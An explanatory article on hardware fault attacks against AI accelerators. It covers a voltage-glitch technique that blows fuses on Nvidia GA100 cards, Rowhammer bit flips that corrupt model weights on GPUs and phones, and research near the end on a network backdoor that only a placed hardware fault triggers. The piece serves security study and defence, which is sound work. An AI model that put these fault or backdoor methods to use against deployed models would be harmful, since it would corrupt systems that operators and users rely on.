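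Now suppose the designer adds a fourth fuse that makes the chip ignore the other three. A manufacturer might want this to rescue chips it had programmed incorrectly. But it also lets the owner change 0 1 1 0 to 0 1 1 1 and use all the memory.

According to Kate, the GA100 has several functions where blowing a fuse gives the owner more access. This would be harmless if only Nvidia could blow fuses, and chips normally prevent customers from doing so. Kate got around this restriction with voltage fault injection, a momentary voltage disturbance that lets the operator permanently blow any fuse on the GA100.

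A designer can store a two-valued setting in two fuses and accept only the patterns 0 1 and 1 0. Blowing the other fuse turns either pattern into 1 1, which the chip can treat as a sign of tampering. Blowing extra fuses would then not help the attacker, although this scheme would not stop the glitch itself.

Nvidia can't change the circuits of chips it has already sold. Its drivers could perhaps reject altered cards, because Kate's cards report the name "NVIDIA Graphics Device" instead of A100. A buyer could also use this name to recognize an altered card offered as genuine.

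### What the glitch means for security

Kate notes that Nvidia also uses fuses for security features, so the ability to blow any fuse could matter for more than memory size. However, the results concern only memory, processing units, PCIe and NVLink, and do not include a stolen key, a forged attestation or access to another person's data.

The glitch may also unlock the A100's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU into separate parts for different users. Kate did not test this, so the experiment does not show whether the separation works on an altered card. The experiment also does not break Nvidia's confidential computing, which started with the H100, a newer chip. Whether the H100 has fuses with the same weakness is unknown.

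Kate's research builds on earlier work by Jon Pry that came closer to the GA100's security functions. Pry defeated a protection against memory errors in the GPU's secure coprocessor, a small separate processor on the chip. Another researcher independently found the same voltage weakness as Kate. Kate informed Nvidia before publishing and released some of the tools, arguing that the public should have the information.

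Used cards like this one are useful to both researchers and attackers. Blowing the wrong fuse can permanently damage a chip, so it is much easier to experiment on a discarded mining card than on an expensive A100. Findings about the GA100's fuses and startup should largely apply to the A100s in data centers, which use the same chip. An insider would still have to remove an A100 from its server and work on it at a bench, and it is not clear what they would gain by altering its fuses. Kate owned the card and gained an A100's worth of performance, which hurt Nvidia but not anyone whose data the card had processed.

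### Data-center GPUs, TPUs and phones

These teams flipped bits only on workstation and gaming cards with GDDR6 memory. Some cloud companies rent out such cards, but large language models mostly run on data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

Lin and colleagues' 2025 method failed to flip bits on the A100. This is encouraging, but the same method produced only 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, where GPUThor produced at least 72,000 a year later. A method that much stronger might also work on the A100. Lin and colleagues expected error correction inside the memory chips of the H100 and RTX 5090 to hide single flips, but warned that attacks that flip several bits at once might get past it.

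None of these teams attacked a TPU. Google's current TPUs use high-bandwidth memory, and customers normally program them through a compiler that gives less control over individual memory accesses than an Nvidia GPU allows. Both differences should make Rowhammer harder, but they don't rule it out.

Accelerators in phones, by contrast, usually share the main memory, and researchers have already flipped bits in the type of memory phones use. An attacker could therefore try to damage a model from a program on the main processor. The damage would depend on the number format. If a chip stores the weight 0.5 as the 8-bit integer 64, on a scale where 128 stands for 1, flipping the top bit gives −64, or −0.5. That is a large error for one weight, but far smaller than the jump from 0.5 to 32,768 that a single flip can cause in a 16-bit floating-point number. Hommes and colleagues cite an experiment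 that also found 8-bit integers more resistant to a single fault than floating-point numbers. In this respect, 8-bit chips such as the Edge TPU have an advantage over Apple's Neural Engine, which mostly multiplies 16-bit numbers.

Researchers have also caused physical faults in small accelerators. Hommes and colleagues describe an attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 in which 21 percent of electromagnetic pulses made a network misclassify its input. In their own experiment, on a simple microcontroller, they trained a network with a backdoor that only a carefully placed fault could trigger. The network otherwise behaved normally, so inspecting its inputs would not reveal the attack. Their overview of 18 such experiments covers microcontrollers, FPGAs and the Intel stick, but no TPU or phone processor.

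Kate's fuse attack depends on how Nvidia designed one chip, so it does not carry over directly to other manufacturers' chips. But voltage glitches in general can affect any chip that lacks voltage monitors like those in Apple's Secure Enclave.
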